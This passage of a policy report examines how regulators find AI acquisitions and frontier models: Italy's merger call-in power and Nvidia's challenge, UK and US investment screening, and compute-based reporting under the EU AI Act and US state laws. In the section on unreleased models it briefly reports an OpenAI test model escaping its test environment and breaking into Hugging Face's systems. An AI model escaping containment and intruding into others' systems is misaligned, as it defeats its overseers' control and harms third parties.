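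The judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before the Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*). The question concerns a weakness in the first plea. The General Court reviews what the Commission did, and an Italian court was the obvious place to argue that Italian law is too vague. Questions at a hearing are a poor guide to the result, though, and no judgment had been reported by early December 2026, almost nine months after the hearing.

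If Nvidia wins, national authorities would keep their call-in powers but could no longer refer the deals they call in to the European Commission. Geoffrey Gray, a member of Ireland's competition authority, said this would create a "huge headache", with several national authorities reviewing the same deal at different times (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). Companies would also be affected, since one purpose of Article 22 is to spare them parallel reviews. The law firm Weil expects that another defeat for the Commission would bring stronger calls to amend the Regulation, either by lowering its thresholds or by adding an explicit right to refer such deals.

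### Seven call-ins in 2024 and apparently none since

Nvidia's purchase was unusual among the deals AGCM called in or accepted from volunteers in 2024. Most were in old industries with local markets.

| Sector | What happened |
|---|---|
| Port terminals in Genoa (Ignazio Messina and Terminal San Giorgio) | Cleared with conditions after an in-depth investigation |
| Cement and concrete (Alpacem and Buzzi Unicem) | Cleared with conditions after an in-depth investigation |
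| Sterilisation of medical devices | Companies gave up the deal during an in-depth investigation |
| Chips for data centres (Nvidia and Run:ai) | Referred to the Commission, cleared without conditions |
| Wood waste | No in-depth investigation |
| Chipboard panels | No in-depth investigation |
| High-end motion sensors | No in-depth investigation |

Three of the seven called-in deals led to an in-depth investigation in Italy, and all three were changed or collapsed. AGCM examined 101 mergers that year and investigated six in depth. If the 101 include the seven, only three of the other 94, about 3%, were investigated in depth. A higher rate is expected when an authority picks its cases, but these results do show that the ordinary thresholds were missing deals with real problems. Those deals were in ports and cement, while the Commission considered the AI deal harmless.

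AGCM examined 95 mergers in 2025 but does not seem to have used the power that year or in the first half of 2026, according to the Italian lawyers writing in Chambers. They conclude that call-ins are unlikely to become routine. Elisabetta Iossa, one of AGCM's commissioners, nevertheless said in December 2025 that the power was working well (Ferrari (2025), in *New EU merger guidance must be evidence-based, Italy's antitrust commissioner says*). An unused power could still be working if it deters companies from bad deals. But the lack of call-ins could equally mean that nobody complained and AGCM found nothing by itself.

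### The other European powers

According to Weil, competition authorities in eight EU countries had call-in powers in early 2025: Italy, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden. Gray counted nine countries in June 2026 and said another 12 were due to get the power in the coming years, which would bring the total to 21 of the 27 member states.

The other authorities have hardly used their call-in powers. Gray said that, apart from Italy, nearly all of the nine had called in only one merger each. Adding Italy's seven gives roughly 15 in total. At least four of the powers already existed by 2021. Gray was speaking at a conference and did not give a breakdown by country or the outcomes. The count would also leave out cases in which an authority asked questions about a deal but did not call it in.

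Several countries have considered adding a power of their own:

- In January 2025 the French authority consulted on three options: a call-in power with numerical and other criteria, a duty to file for companies with significant market power, or relying on ordinary antitrust law after the fact.
- The Dutch authority was considering a rise of a third in its turnover thresholds, together with a call-in power for deals in which one company has turnover of, say, €30 million and the other has none.
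- The Czech authority proposed a general call-in power.

The second French option would work quite differently for AI. Like the UK's rule for designated firms, it would require powerful companies to report their purchases, so the authority would not have to search for them. It would probably cover Nvidia, unlike the EU's reporting duty for gatekeepers. The third option is the *Towercast* route, which Belgium's authority has used to investigate a tie-up between two of the country's main flour suppliers.

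### Fewer filings, and the problem of finding deals

Gray calls call-in powers "pro-business". Ireland's thresholds were so low that its authority handled about 100 mergers in 2025, many of which had very little effect on competition. New thresholds from 1 July 2026 were due to remove about half of these cases, so a company with an ordinary small deal would have nothing to file, though the authority could still call in deals below the thresholds.

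Germany's government estimates that a full first-phase filing costs about €18,700 before fees. At that rate, 50 fewer filings a year would save companies in Ireland a modest sum, a little over €900,000, and would free officials for harder cases.

After the United States raised its notification threshold in 2001, the agencies could still challenge deals that no longer needed a filing, but they almost stopped investigating them. A call-in power is somewhat better than a power to challenge deals, because it lets the authority demand a full filing and, in some countries, refer the deal to Brussels. But it has the same weakness, because officials do not know about a deal unless somebody tells them or they go looking.

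An authority that waits for competitors to complain will hear less about mergers between direct competitors, which tend to be the more dangerous kind. A rival that fears losing access to an important supplier has good reason to write to the authority, and the Run:ai deal fits that pattern, whoever alerted AGCM. But a rival that expects prices to rise after two of its competitors merge has a reason to keep quiet, because it may gain too, as the American studies of deals just below the filing threshold suggest.

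Press monitoring finds large announced acquisitions. It is much less reliable at detecting the purchase of a ten-person laboratory at an undisclosed price, or a deal whose important terms are in a private letter. Even the UK's mergers intelligence unit missed Google's consultation rights at Anthropic for 18 months.

The Italian time limit makes this worse because it runs from closing, whether or not anyone outside knows about the deal. If a buyer keeps a purchase quiet for six months after closing, AGCM can no longer call it in. The UK's time limit does not start until the main facts are known, so a company gains nothing by hiding a deal.

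AGCM has run a whistleblowing platform since 2023, and some of the complaints about mergers came through it. In August 2026 a Rome court rejected a utility group's objections and confirmed that AGCM may demand information from companies under the call-in rules before it opens a formal investigation (Ferrari, 2026, *Italian merger watchdog can demand information before formal probe, court says*).

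AGCM also receives the gatekeepers' reports under the Digital Markets Act. Most of the 2025 reports concerned AI, and AGCM seems to have called in none of the deals. Lack of information cannot explain that, at least for purchases by Google, Microsoft and the other gatekeepers. Either the deals posed no concrete risk in Italy, or AGCM, a national authority that watches many industries, had more pressing work.

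### What companies can know in advance

The usual objection to call-in powers is that a buyer cannot tell whether its deal is final. Lawyers in Chambers describe the Italian power as an "unpredictable but real source of regulatory risk", particularly for purchases of innovative companies. One AGCM commissioner says that two years of use did not produce the uncertainty that industry had feared (reported in MLex's *Record shows no legal uncertainty with Italy's M&A 'call in' powers*). Call-ins have been rare, but that is less reassuring to a company planning the sort of deal that AGCM might pick, and Nvidia's lawsuit is itself about uncertainty.

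Italy offers companies three protections, and they help most with ordinary deals.

AGCM's six-month limit for demanding a filing starts at closing. If a buyer signs in January and closes in September, AGCM can still demand a filing the following March, 14 months after the signing. By then the buyer may have merged the two companies' engineering teams.

AGCM says it is unlikely to call in a merger of competitors with a combined market share below 25%, or one that barely changes concentration. It measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares. Four companies with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give an index of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A merger of companies with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, so combining the two smallest adds 400. Where the index is above 2,000, AGCM normally sees no concrete risk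 if the increase is below 150.

Concentration thresholds work for cement, but they can make a dominant company's purchase of a start-up look safe even when it might remove the one company that could have challenged the leader. A buyer with 88% of a market that takes over a rival with 0.5% adds only 88 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. AGCM therefore allows for exceptions in "particular circumstances" and can look past market shares when the target is a promising start-up. That is sensible, but it means the buyer of a promising AI start-up cannot rely on the safe harbour. For deals between companies that do not compete, the safe harbour requires shares below 30%, so Nvidia's chip business does not qualify.

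**Voluntary clearance.** Companies can describe a deal to AGCM up to two months after closing and ask whether it wants a filing. In August 2026 AGCM cut its time to reply from 60 days to 30 (MLex's *Italy tightens deadline for merger call-in decisions* (2026)). Combined with the call-in power, this procedure resembles the UK's briefing papers. The awkward difference is that companies must explain fully why their deal could harm competition in Italy, even if they think it is harmless. AGCM tightened the rules in this way in 2024 to discourage needless requests.

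A cautious buyer would face the same choice in every country with a call-in power. The Wolters Kluwer article cites the competition lawyer Alan Riley, who expects differing national powers to be unpredictable and expensive for both authorities and companies, because buyers will notify several authorities as a precaution. If each notice cost as much as the short notice planned in Germany, about €6,200, notifying 21 authorities would cost roughly €130,000. That is negligible for Nvidia on a $700 million purchase but noticeable on a $5 million one, and many purchases of AI teams are closer to that size. Riley suggests that the national authorities publish a joint notice on how they will use Article 22 for purchases of this kind, so that a company could read one set of criteria before it signs.

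## Deal filings triggered by AI technology: UK and US investment screening

Competition authorities mostly notice an AI deal because of its price, the companies' sales or a press report. Under two national security laws, the duty to file depends on the target's technology instead. In the United Kingdom, a buyer must get government approval before taking more than 25% of a company that does certain kinds of AI work. In the United States, an investor must notify the Treasury of many investments in Chinese developers that trained models using more than a set amount of computing. Both laws cover small companies with no sales.

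The UK government uses its investment screening law to keep sensitive businesses away from buyers who could pose a security risk, while the US government uses its law to keep American money and expertise from supporting China's military technology. Filings under either law could alert officials to deals that merger control misses, although neither law is about concentration.

### The UK definition of AI work

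The National Security and Investment Act 2021 took effect in January 2022. Regulations under it list 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including defence, energy and AI. White & Case's *UK FDI* explains that when a target works in one of these areas in the UK, the buyer may not close the deal until the government clears it.

The regulations define AI as technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive its environment through data, interpret data by automated processing that approximates cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions towards a specific objective. This definition covers a great deal of modern software, so the regulations also require a sensitive purpose. The target must research AI, or make products that use it, for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security.

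Under the UK rules, the buyer must file when its share of the company's capital or votes passes 25%, passes 50% or reaches 75%, or when its votes alone let it pass or block any class of shareholder resolution. Non-voting shares count as capital, so a stake like Meta's 49% of Scale AI, which fell outside the US merger filing rules, would meet the UK ownership test. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are too small to meet it.

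A notifiable deal that closes without approval is void, and the buyer risks a fine of up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. British buyers must file as well as foreign ones, so the duty already covers a merger of two British AI companies.

The listed purposes fit frontier developers awkwardly. A company that trains a general language model may not intend it for tracking people or building robots. If it also sells the model for finding software flaws, it probably falls under the cyber security purpose.

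### 1,324 filings and nine orders

The government publishes figures each year. The table covers the year to March 2026.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Notifications received | 1,324 |
| of which mandatory | 1,135 |
| of which voluntary | 147 |
| of which retrospective, for deals already closed | 42 |
| Notified deals reviewed | 1,220 |
| Notified deals called in for a full assessment | 54 |
| Deals called in that nobody had notified | 6 |
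| Deals allowed with conditions | 8 |
| Deals blocked | 1 |

Notifications rose by 15% in a year and by 46% in two, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Bristows calculates that the government called in 4.4% of the notified deals it reviewed, almost the same as the 4.5% it called in the year before. It made nine final orders, which impose conditions on a deal or block it, equal to about 0.7% of the deals reviewed. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that 98.9% of deals went ahead without intervention.

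AI makes up a modest part of UK investment screening. Defence accounted for 58% of all notifications, though a deal can fall into several areas at once. According to Mondaq's *Developing trends from the latest annual report*, AI was the fifth most common area among deals called in during the year to March 2025. It ranked below advanced materials, which featured in 27% of call-ins. The government called in about 50 notified deals that year, so AI probably featured in a dozen or so at most. Defence led again in the latest year.

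The 42 retrospective notifications are rare evidence of non-compliance. Companies send them to validate a deal that needed approval but closed without it. If each would otherwise have been a mandatory filing, about 3.6% of the mandatory filings that reached the government came late. The true share of missed filings must be higher, because some companies never notice or never report their mistake.

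### Why most filings were harmless

The UK filing duty depends on the target's work and the size of the stake, not on who the buyer is. A British pension fund and a foreign state's arms manufacturer would both have to file if they bought 30% of a drone software company. Officials can usually see from the form that a buyer like the pension fund poses no threat, and they clear most deals within 30 working days. The government says that the vast majority of investment poses no risk to national security.

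The penalties also encourage caution. A lawyer who is unsure whether a client's image-recognition software is covered will normally advise filing, because the government charges no fee and preparing the form costs far less than a void deal.

The low yield also leaves out buyers who expected a refusal and never signed a deal.

The filing burden is probably moderate for most deals, but the UK government has not estimated it in its recent reforms. If each filing cost what Germany's government assumes for a full merger filing, about €18,700, the 1,324 filings would have cost companies around €25 million, or almost €2.8 million for each final order. This estimate is crude because the two forms differ. Longer reviews are much more burdensome because of the delay, with complex cases taking about 110 working days according to Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025-26 Annual Report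 Published*.

In December 2024, the UK government published a legally required review of its own regulations. It found that they were generally working well but could be improved, according to its *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). The government's evidence from users is mostly about clarity. In a later consultation, 78% of online respondents said they understood what makes a call-in more likely, up from 63% in 2023. Those figures reveal little about whether the 17 areas cover the right deals. The six deals that officials found by monitoring the market and called in without a notification are better evidence of gaps.

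### The 2026 changes to the AI definition

In July 2025 the UK government proposed to exempt companies from mandatory notification if they only use off-the-shelf AI in their internal work. It also proposed to add companies whose development of AI systems creates or improves AI capabilities, speeds up computation, or produces technology that consumers cannot get. Some of the 25 organisations that commented on the AI proposals thought the rules would still cover routine business activity.

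The government responded on 12 March 2026 by promising a narrower text. It will cover companies that create or modify AI systems, and exclude most companies that only use them, including under licence. It will also exclude some routine modifications and tests.

The effect on the number of filings will be small. The government estimates that the whole package will lead to between about 10 fewer and about 35 more notifications a year (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The changes need new legislation, and in July 2026 law firms were still describing them as proposals.

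Some respondents asked for a compute threshold in the definition, but the government's list of next steps does not include one. A threshold would be easier to apply than a list of purposes, but it would fit the Act's aim badly, because a ten-person company can write dangerous targeting software for drones with very little training compute. It would better suit a government worried about concentration, because the companies that government most wants to watch use the most compute.

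### Compute thresholds for investments in Chinese AI

The US outbound investment rules apply to Americans who invest in certain semiconductor, quantum technology and AI companies in or connected to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. President Biden ordered the programme in August 2023, and it took effect on 2 January 2025.

The AI rules in the US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) depend partly on whether the number of calculations a developer used to train a model exceeds set levels. Researchers usually count these calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP), but the Treasury also includes whole-number calculations.

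| Compute used to train the model | Duty on the American investor |
|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | Investment prohibited |
| More than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Investment prohibited |
| More than 10^23 operations | Notify the Treasury |
| 10^23 operations or fewer | No duty, unless the intended use is sensitive |

Each compute threshold is ten times the one below it, so the general prohibition threshold is 100 times the notification threshold. The lower threshold for biological data covers models trained on material such as DNA sequences. These models could help someone design a pathogen.

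The rules also depend on the model's purpose. They prohibit investments in developers of AI meant for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, and require notification for some other uses, such as cyber security and the control of robots. An investment that would normally need only a notification is illegal if the Chinese company is on one of several US government blacklists.

The Treasury chose 10^23 by looking at which Chinese models it would cover. That level was at the lower end of the range for large models released by 2024. For the prohibition, the Treasury considered 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26. Several commenters preferred 10^26, to match the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The Treasury chose 10^25 because that threshold already covered a number of Chinese models with implications for national security.

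One commenter proposed an additional trigger based on the computing clusters needed to train frontier models. The Treasury left this for a later update because it needed more time to work out how to exclude clusters with ordinary commercial uses.

### How an investor can know a target's training compute

A buyer can find a company's sales in its accounts, but no accounting rule requires a developer to record training compute, so an investor has to ask about it. The US Treasury treats investors as knowing whatever they could have learned through a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", even if they never made one. Such an inquiry includes asking the target questions and seeking promises in the contract.

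A developer can estimate how much compute it used from the number of chips and how long it ran them. An outsider can only check whether that estimate is plausible, for instance by comparing it with the company's chip purchases or its models' performance. Commenters warned that Chinese law was making even basic company information harder to obtain.

Early investments are harder to screen because a start-up often raises money for training that has not happened yet, so the only evidence is the founders' plan. The Treasury acknowledges that a young company's intended use for an AI system can be hard to establish, and judges investors on the information available at the time of the deal. An investor who learns later that a deal was covered has 30 days to report it.

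An investor who underestimates a model's training compute near 10^23 operations can miss a required notification, while the same error near 10^25 can lead them to make an illegal investment. When the Treasury issued the rule, the maximum civil penalty was the greater of $368,136 and twice the value of the deal.

Commenters asked the Treasury to publish a list of covered companies, which would have spared investors these estimates. The Treasury refused because the list would change often and miss companies, and companies could restructure to stay off it. It also declined to give opinions on individual deals in advance.

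### The cost estimate and about 100 notifications

The Treasury used PitchBook, a commercial database of private investments, to estimate how many deals the rules would affect. Between about 2021 and 2023, PitchBook recorded an average of 106 potentially relevant American investments a year in China, by 60 investors. The Treasury tripled both figures to allow for deals missing from the data, which gave 318 deals a year by 180 investors.

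For an earlier draft, which assumed 212 deals a year, the Treasury estimated that investors would face direct costs of $2.8 million to $6.1 million a year and spend about 21,200 hours, or 100 hours a deal. The final rule kept the assumptions about time and pay, so its higher number of deals implies a cost of about $4.2 million to $9.2 million and roughly 31,800 hours. One commenter thought the true cost was at least ten times the draft estimate, but the Treasury said the commenter gave no supporting data.

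These figures cover reading the rule, checking deals and filing. They leave out the return that investors lose on a prohibited deal and the deals they avoid because checking is too much trouble. The Treasury considered the effect of avoided deals tiny, reasoning that nobody would abandon a much better investment over the cost of checking it.

The US Treasury received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, banks and individuals, and covered semiconductors as well as AI. The notifications average about 57 a year, roughly half the annual average number of deals that PitchBook counted before the rules. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the rules banned some of the kinds of deals that PitchBook counted and probably discouraged others. Some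 investors may also have failed to file, and the Treasury says it has been monitoring unnotified or potentially prohibited investments.

If investors did spend 31,800 hours a year checking deals, the industry spent about 560 hours per notification. The actual number is probably lower, since fewer investors now consider such deals.

AiSeek's online news summary *U.S. Treasury proposes expanding high-tech investment restrictions* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Treasury fined an American company $200,000 because its subsidiary had invested $92,500 in a Chinese AI and robotics company without reporting it. If the report is right, even very small deals can lead to a fine.

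### Congress and the proposed ban

In December 2025 Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which gives the outbound investment programme a permanent legal basis. The programme previously depended on an executive order, which a later president could have withdrawn. The Act adds Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba to the countries covered, and adds technologies such as hypersonic systems. According to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025), the existing rules stay in force until new ones, due by 13 March 2027, replace them.

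The Treasury proposed those new rules on 22 October 2026, with comments due by 7 December. They would drop the compute thresholds for AI. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) describes a general ban on investing in covered companies that develop any "super intelligence system", the administration's term for AI. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the term would include agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. The ban would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exempt many financial investments, including purchases of listed shares (Wiseman and Tang, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, 2026).

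In 2024 the US Treasury expected to update its compute thresholds from time to time, but less than two years after the rules took effect, it proposed to drop them. Rhodium Group attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which makes a single benchmark a poor way to identify advanced models. Other laws with fixed compute thresholds could have the same problem, though regulators elsewhere may find it easier to adjust their thresholds than to justify banning every deal.

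A ban also gives a government less information than a filing duty. The Treasury required notifications partly because nobody had precise data on American investment in Chinese AI. If the new rule takes effect as proposed, American investors will stop reporting these stakes because they will no longer be allowed to buy them. Chinese developers can still raise money from investors in other countries, who do not have to report to the Treasury.

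The proposal would, however, make it harder for a company to escape the rules by moving its legal home. Rhodium Group gives the example of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore. The Treasury struggled to justify its review of an investment in Manus by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. Under the proposal, the Treasury could consider where a company mainly does business and who directs its management.

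### The same triggers for domestic deals

The US outbound rules could reveal a good deal about domestic consolidation if Congress applied their notification threshold of 10^23 operations to American developers. They cover small stakes, convertible loans, joint ventures and some investments through funds, with no general minimum percentage. Under such a rule, Amazon's early convertible notes in Anthropic would have been reportable years before any shares changed hands. Shares in a listed company are exempt if they carry only the usual rights of a minority shareholder, so some later purchases would go unreported once a developer was listed.

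Investors file within 30 days after a deal closes, so a domestic version of this filing requirement would not delay deals. Officials would learn of a deal too late to block its closing, but the requirement would cost companies much less than a waiting period.

A compute threshold based on past training would still have come too late for Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI in July 2019, as the German test of local activity did. OpenAI's largest published language model at the time was GPT-2, which took roughly 10^21 operations to train, about a hundredth of the 10^23 notification level. OpenAI passed that level only with GPT-3 in 2020.

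The UK trigger would be more likely to catch deals involving young laboratories, because it depends on the kind of work they do and not on its scale. If Google were buying DeepMind today, the planned definition would almost certainly require a filing, since DeepMind develops AI systems in Britain. But the UK duty applies only to stakes above 25%, so it would miss most of the minority stakes that cloud companies have bought in AI developers. It also applies only if the target does the relevant work in the UK.

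Neither law requires parties to notify hire-and-licence deals. The US rules cover equity, certain loans and new ventures, but not an ordinary technology licence or a job offer. Under the UK Act, however, ministers who suspect a security risk can call in the purchase of an asset, including know-how and software. A licence can qualify if it lets the buyer use the technology. In July 2022 the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, the first deal it blocked under the Act.

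That power could in principle reach a non-exclusive licence like those Google and Nvidia have bought, provided the technology had a sufficient link to the UK. Ministers generally have to act within six months of learning about a deal and within five years of the deal itself. But the government has to find the licence first, and the power would not cover hiring engineers without acquiring any technology.

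Officials would also need to ask different questions about the filings. A large British or American technology company is usually a low-risk buyer in national security terms, so the UK's Investment Security Unit, which handles the filings, might clear its purchase of a promising AI laboratory within weeks, even though the same buyer would worry a competition authority. The US outbound rules keep filings confidential but let the Treasury share them with other agencies when they matter for national security, and that exception might not cover an FTC competition inquiry. A domestic version would need an explicit right to share filings for competition inquiries.

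## Compute thresholds for reporting AI models

A duty to report models trained with more than a set amount of compute can reveal when a developer has pulled ahead of its competitors simply by training a better model, which merger control and investment screening would not. The EU has had such a duty since August 2025. The United States introduced one in 2023 and revoked it in January 2025, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws for developers of the largest models.

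### How to estimate training compute

A developer that knows its hardware can estimate training compute by multiplying four numbers:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

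Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. At 35% utilisation the chips together perform 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 7 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The run passes 10^23 FLOP after four hours and 10^25 after about 17 days. It would need 165 days to reach 10^26.

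Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers, and near a threshold it can determine whether the total crosses it. If the company stopped after 16 days, the total would be 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 35% utilisation and 1.1 × 10^25 at 40%.

Developers can also estimate training compute from the model's design. The EU accepts either approach, according to the law firm BCLP's guide *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. A common approximation for a language model is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a short piece of text) in the training data. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same figure Epoch AI lists for that model.

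Both methods are easy for the developer, which has the records. Outsiders usually know neither the chip count nor the size of the training data, so they have to rely on the developer or guess.

### The EU's duty to notify

The EU's AI Act imposes different duties above two levels of training compute.

| Training compute | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Usually a "general-purpose" model. The developer must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. |
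| More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. |

The Act sets the higher level. The lower one comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) and is roughly the compute developers typically use to train a model with a billion parameters. The lower level is only an indicator. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, because it can do only one thing.

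The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but chose it because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The alternative, a list of abilities that a model must have, did not seem feasible for models with so many uses.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that the model will pass it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The developer normally learns this early, because training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute in advance, according to the preamble to the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. If the company in the example fixed its plan before training started, its deadline would fall no later than day 14, three days before the model passed the threshold and 11 weeks before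 training ended.

The Commission can therefore learn about a model well before the public does. But the developer can continue training without waiting for an answer, much as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act can complete a deal after reporting it.

The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* lists the estimated compute and the method of calculation as required contents.

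When reporting a model, the developer can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission must reject the argument if the developer does not support it well enough, and the developer must then meet all the extra duties. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows far more about the model than officials do.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent experts. It applies criteria in an annex to the Act. The Commission says a high degree of autonomy or the ability to use software tools can be decisive for the models behind AI agents. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it presents new reasons. As with a call-in power over deals, officials must first know that the model exists and what it can do.

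### Models that never reach the market

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and its duties fall on "providers", who place models on the market. Zhang Ying (2026), writing for the Chinese site Huxiu, considers this a structural gap. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was testing the model internally and did not intend to release it, so it is unclear whether the Act's duties applied.

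The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the main training run, so a developer preparing a model for sale has duties before release. The two-week deadline would make little sense otherwise. The Act is harder to apply to a model that the developer keeps for itself, for instance to speed up its own research.

This gap matters more for concentration than for consumer protection. A developer with a large lead may have good reason to keep its best model for internal use, and might then notify the Commission only about the weaker models it sells.

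### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, require safety measures, order developers to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the "first tool of choice" and penalties as the fallback.

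Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Zhang writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among more than 30 recipients, and that the Commission did not publish the full list.

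There appears to be no public count of the models that developers have notified. The number of recipients, about 30, is not a substitute, because some recipients had no model above 10^25 FLOP and some developers have several. The Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Without a complete list, nobody outside the Commission can check for missing models or estimate how many developers have ignored the duty.

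The European Commission can find such developers through two channels announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a secure one for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on other developers' models. An engineer who worked on a training run would know roughly how much compute it used.

### The US reporting duty that ended in January 2025

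President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from any company that was training, or intended to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training plans and security measures, who owned and held the finished model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and the results of the model's safety tests.

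The order also required companies to report the location and total capacity of any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. About 100,000 H100 chips would reach that threshold at peak speed. At 35% utilisation, such a cluster would take 33 days to perform 10^26 operations, so officials could learn of the hardware before a developer had decided which model to train.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making this a quarterly report that would also cover activities planned for the next six months. It expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds. If each report took 100 hours, 15 companies filing four reports each would spend 6,000 hours a year, compared with about 260,000 extra hours a year for the FTC's longer merger form. When a trigger applies to so few companies, regulators can require a lot of work from each one while keeping the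 total burden small.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised its proposal. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, which xAI released the following month, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. The duty therefore ended just as finished models began to reach its threshold, and there is no record of how well it would have worked.

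### Compute and revenue tests in three states

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Compute used for fine-tuning and later changes to the model counts towards the total. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and have the heaviest duties. They must publish their safety frameworks and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Smaller frontier developers still have to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

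New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $500 million in revenue. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also register with the state, which will give officials a list of companies rather than models. A similar law in Illinois also requires yearly outside audits.

These laws all work somewhat differently from the EU's. In California, a developer decides for itself whether it meets the tests and does not have to tell the state when a training run passes 10^26 operations. Zhang notes that Illinois explicitly regulates model development, but that the state laws' main disclosure duties still arise when a developer releases a model. Officials learn about training only indirectly, through audits and reports on internal use.

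Like turnover thresholds in merger control, the revenue test can miss companies with few sales. In California, an AI laboratory that trained a very large model before it had sales would have to report incidents but would not have to publish a safety framework. If a large technology company bought control of it, the buyer's revenue would count, so the full duties would apply after the purchase. The revenue test does exempt small companies from the full duties, which matters more each year as training gets cheaper.

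### How many models pass each threshold

The best public counts come from Epoch AI, which tracks published models. These estimates are probably too low, particularly for smaller models.

| Threshold | Models above it | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | At least 324 | May 2025 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33, and 22 more that might be | Mid-2025 |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 30 by the start of 2027 | Forecast made in May 2025 |
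| 10^26 FLOP | More than 200 by the start of 2030 | Forecast made in May 2025 |

Forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP are very uncertain. Epoch AI projects about 10 by 2027 in its slower scenario and about 80 in its faster one. By 2030, the figures are 61 and 528, respectively.

Twelve developers trained the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of them, and the others include Meta, the Chinese companies Huawei and ByteDance, and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The threshold covered both the leading laboratories and companies some way behind them.

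Epoch AI puts only nine of its 33 estimates in its most reliable category. None of the nine is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which reveal the least about training. For many of these companies' models, Epoch AI estimated training compute from scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for one version of the Chinese model Qwen-2.5, whose true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so a regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold.

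A mandatory report therefore adds most where public information is worst, at the three developers with the most models above the threshold.

### An EU threshold from 2023

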